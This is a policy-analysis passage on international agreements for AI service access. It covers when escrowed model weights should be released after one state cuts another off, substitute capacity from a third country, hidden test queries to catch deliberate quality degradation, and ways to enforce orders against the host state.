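The best argument for releasing weights early is that newer models may have overtaken B's by the time B wins in October 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state locked out for months or years would suffer real harm even if the restriction eventually failed.

The rule can account for this, because a longer wait increases the harm of refusing. If waiting would do 100 units of harm instead of 10, the threshold for releasing the weights falls from 0.95 to 190/290, or 0.66. A panel with strong evidence might well meet that lower threshold.

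But the 100 units should count only the harm that release would prevent but lesser remedies would not. If replacement capacity met 80% of B's needs, the remaining harm would be 20 units, and the threshold would return to 190/210, or 0.90.

The harm of a wrong release also changes over time. A model that has lost most of its value to B has probably lost much of its value to thieves and rivals too. If the harm of a wrong release had fallen from 190 units to 30 by October, and refusal would still do 20 units of harm, the threshold would be 0.60. But an old model can still help someone attack unrepaired systems, so the danger may fade more slowly than the benefit. The delay therefore harms B, but it doesn't justify giving the panel power to release current weights after five days.

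A better option is for B to shorten the wait by asking for a final ruling on the trigger alone within 60 days, leaving compensation until October. The tribunal would have less time for evidence, but it would have only one question to decide.

### Replacement capacity from a third country

Substitute service from a third country, C, is probably the most useful partial remedy because it does not depend on A's cooperation. If C could add 12 billion tokens a day to the 16 billion that B still receives, B would have 70% of its original service, and its government could prioritize hospitals and emergency services. A would pay C, and B would repay A if the tribunal found the cutoff lawful.

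C could run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, to sort security alerts or check code for B, but B would be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a better model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

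B and C would have to prepare well before a dispute. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of at least 64 AI chips, which a state cannot buy and install in a week. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national system for running such models at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise states to store the model's weights at home, since a foreign host can close its service too. C may itself depend on A's chips and export licences. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for advanced AI, so B may have few independent countries to ask.

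### Obeying the order with a worse model

A could comply with an order to restore all 40 billion tokens but quietly make the answers worse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, Anthropic did not at first tell users that Fable 5 was degrading some of their answers, and apologised in June 2026 after this came out.

The order should therefore name the model version and set minimum standards for speed and quality. The panel could mix test questions into B's ordinary traffic and change them regularly, so that A could not recognise them and give better answers only to those. At 200 questions a day, the panel would have 5,000 results after 25 days, enough to detect a fairly small decline before the fuller finding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to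 defeat such checks, so a determined provider might still get away with some deception.

Promising B the same service as A's own civilian agencies would also help. Under such a rule, B could have asked for Mythos on 26 June 2026, when Washington let American companies and agencies use it again. A government would be slower to weaken a model its own departments relied on. It could still avoid the rule by building a separate version for itself, so the quality tests would still be needed.

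### Enforcing an order against the state that hosts the service

If A ignores the panel, no foreign court can make it switch B's account back on. A could waive its state immunity in the agreement, but the waiver would help B more with collecting money than with restoring the service, and only if A had suitable property abroad.

A and B could solve part of this by placing a deposit in C and stating that it exists to satisfy claims under the agreement. The 2004 UN convention on state immunity allows enforcement against property that a state has earmarked for such claims. The deposit could be money or, better, prepaid computing time, which C would release in stages when the panel found that A had not complied. Any escrowed weights should also be held outside A's territory, because A could order a holder at home not to release them.

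Publicity would add some pressure, because a finding by experts whom A helped choose would make it harder for A to repeat its excuse to other customers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to oppose cutoffs, though this did not stop the June 2026 order. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters might care more about a promise to an ally.

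B could also suspend something it had promised A. This is roughly how the WTO works when it authorises the winner of a case to withdraw trade benefits from a loser that does not comply. The threat might matter if B supplied A with minerals or electricity, but many states that depend on foreign AI have little that a leading AI power needs.

Joint control of the computers would be a stronger safeguard, because A would no longer have sole control over access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical alliance, led by the United States, that jointly buys a computing cluster. The alliance could serve every member from one place or send the model weights to licensed bodies in each country. Sending out the weights would protect B better, since A could not cut B off by closing the central site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*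 (2025) goes further and proposes chips whose rules could change only with the signatures of several states, so that even a powerful state could not easily leave the arrangement on its own.

Those plans require A to give up control before any dispute, which may be why joint computing on this scale is still mostly a proposal. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that computing power is easy to meter and to deny, so its owners tend to keep it to themselves. Shared control also carries risks. One plan for hardware controls would let each group of states disable much of the others' AI computing. If A cut off B, B could then do the same to A, but this would harm A's hospitals as well as its government, and a false alarm could shut down both countries' services.

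Defiance could at least make the final decision easier. Whether A was entitled to limit B's account may remain uncertain for months, but the panel could establish with near certainty whether A restored the account when told to. The agreement could therefore make 60 days of proven disobedience a separate trigger for releasing the weights, once the tribunal had confirmed it. That would make a probability of 0.95 achievable. It would also make A reluctant to put its best model in escrow, so B might have to accept last year's model instead.
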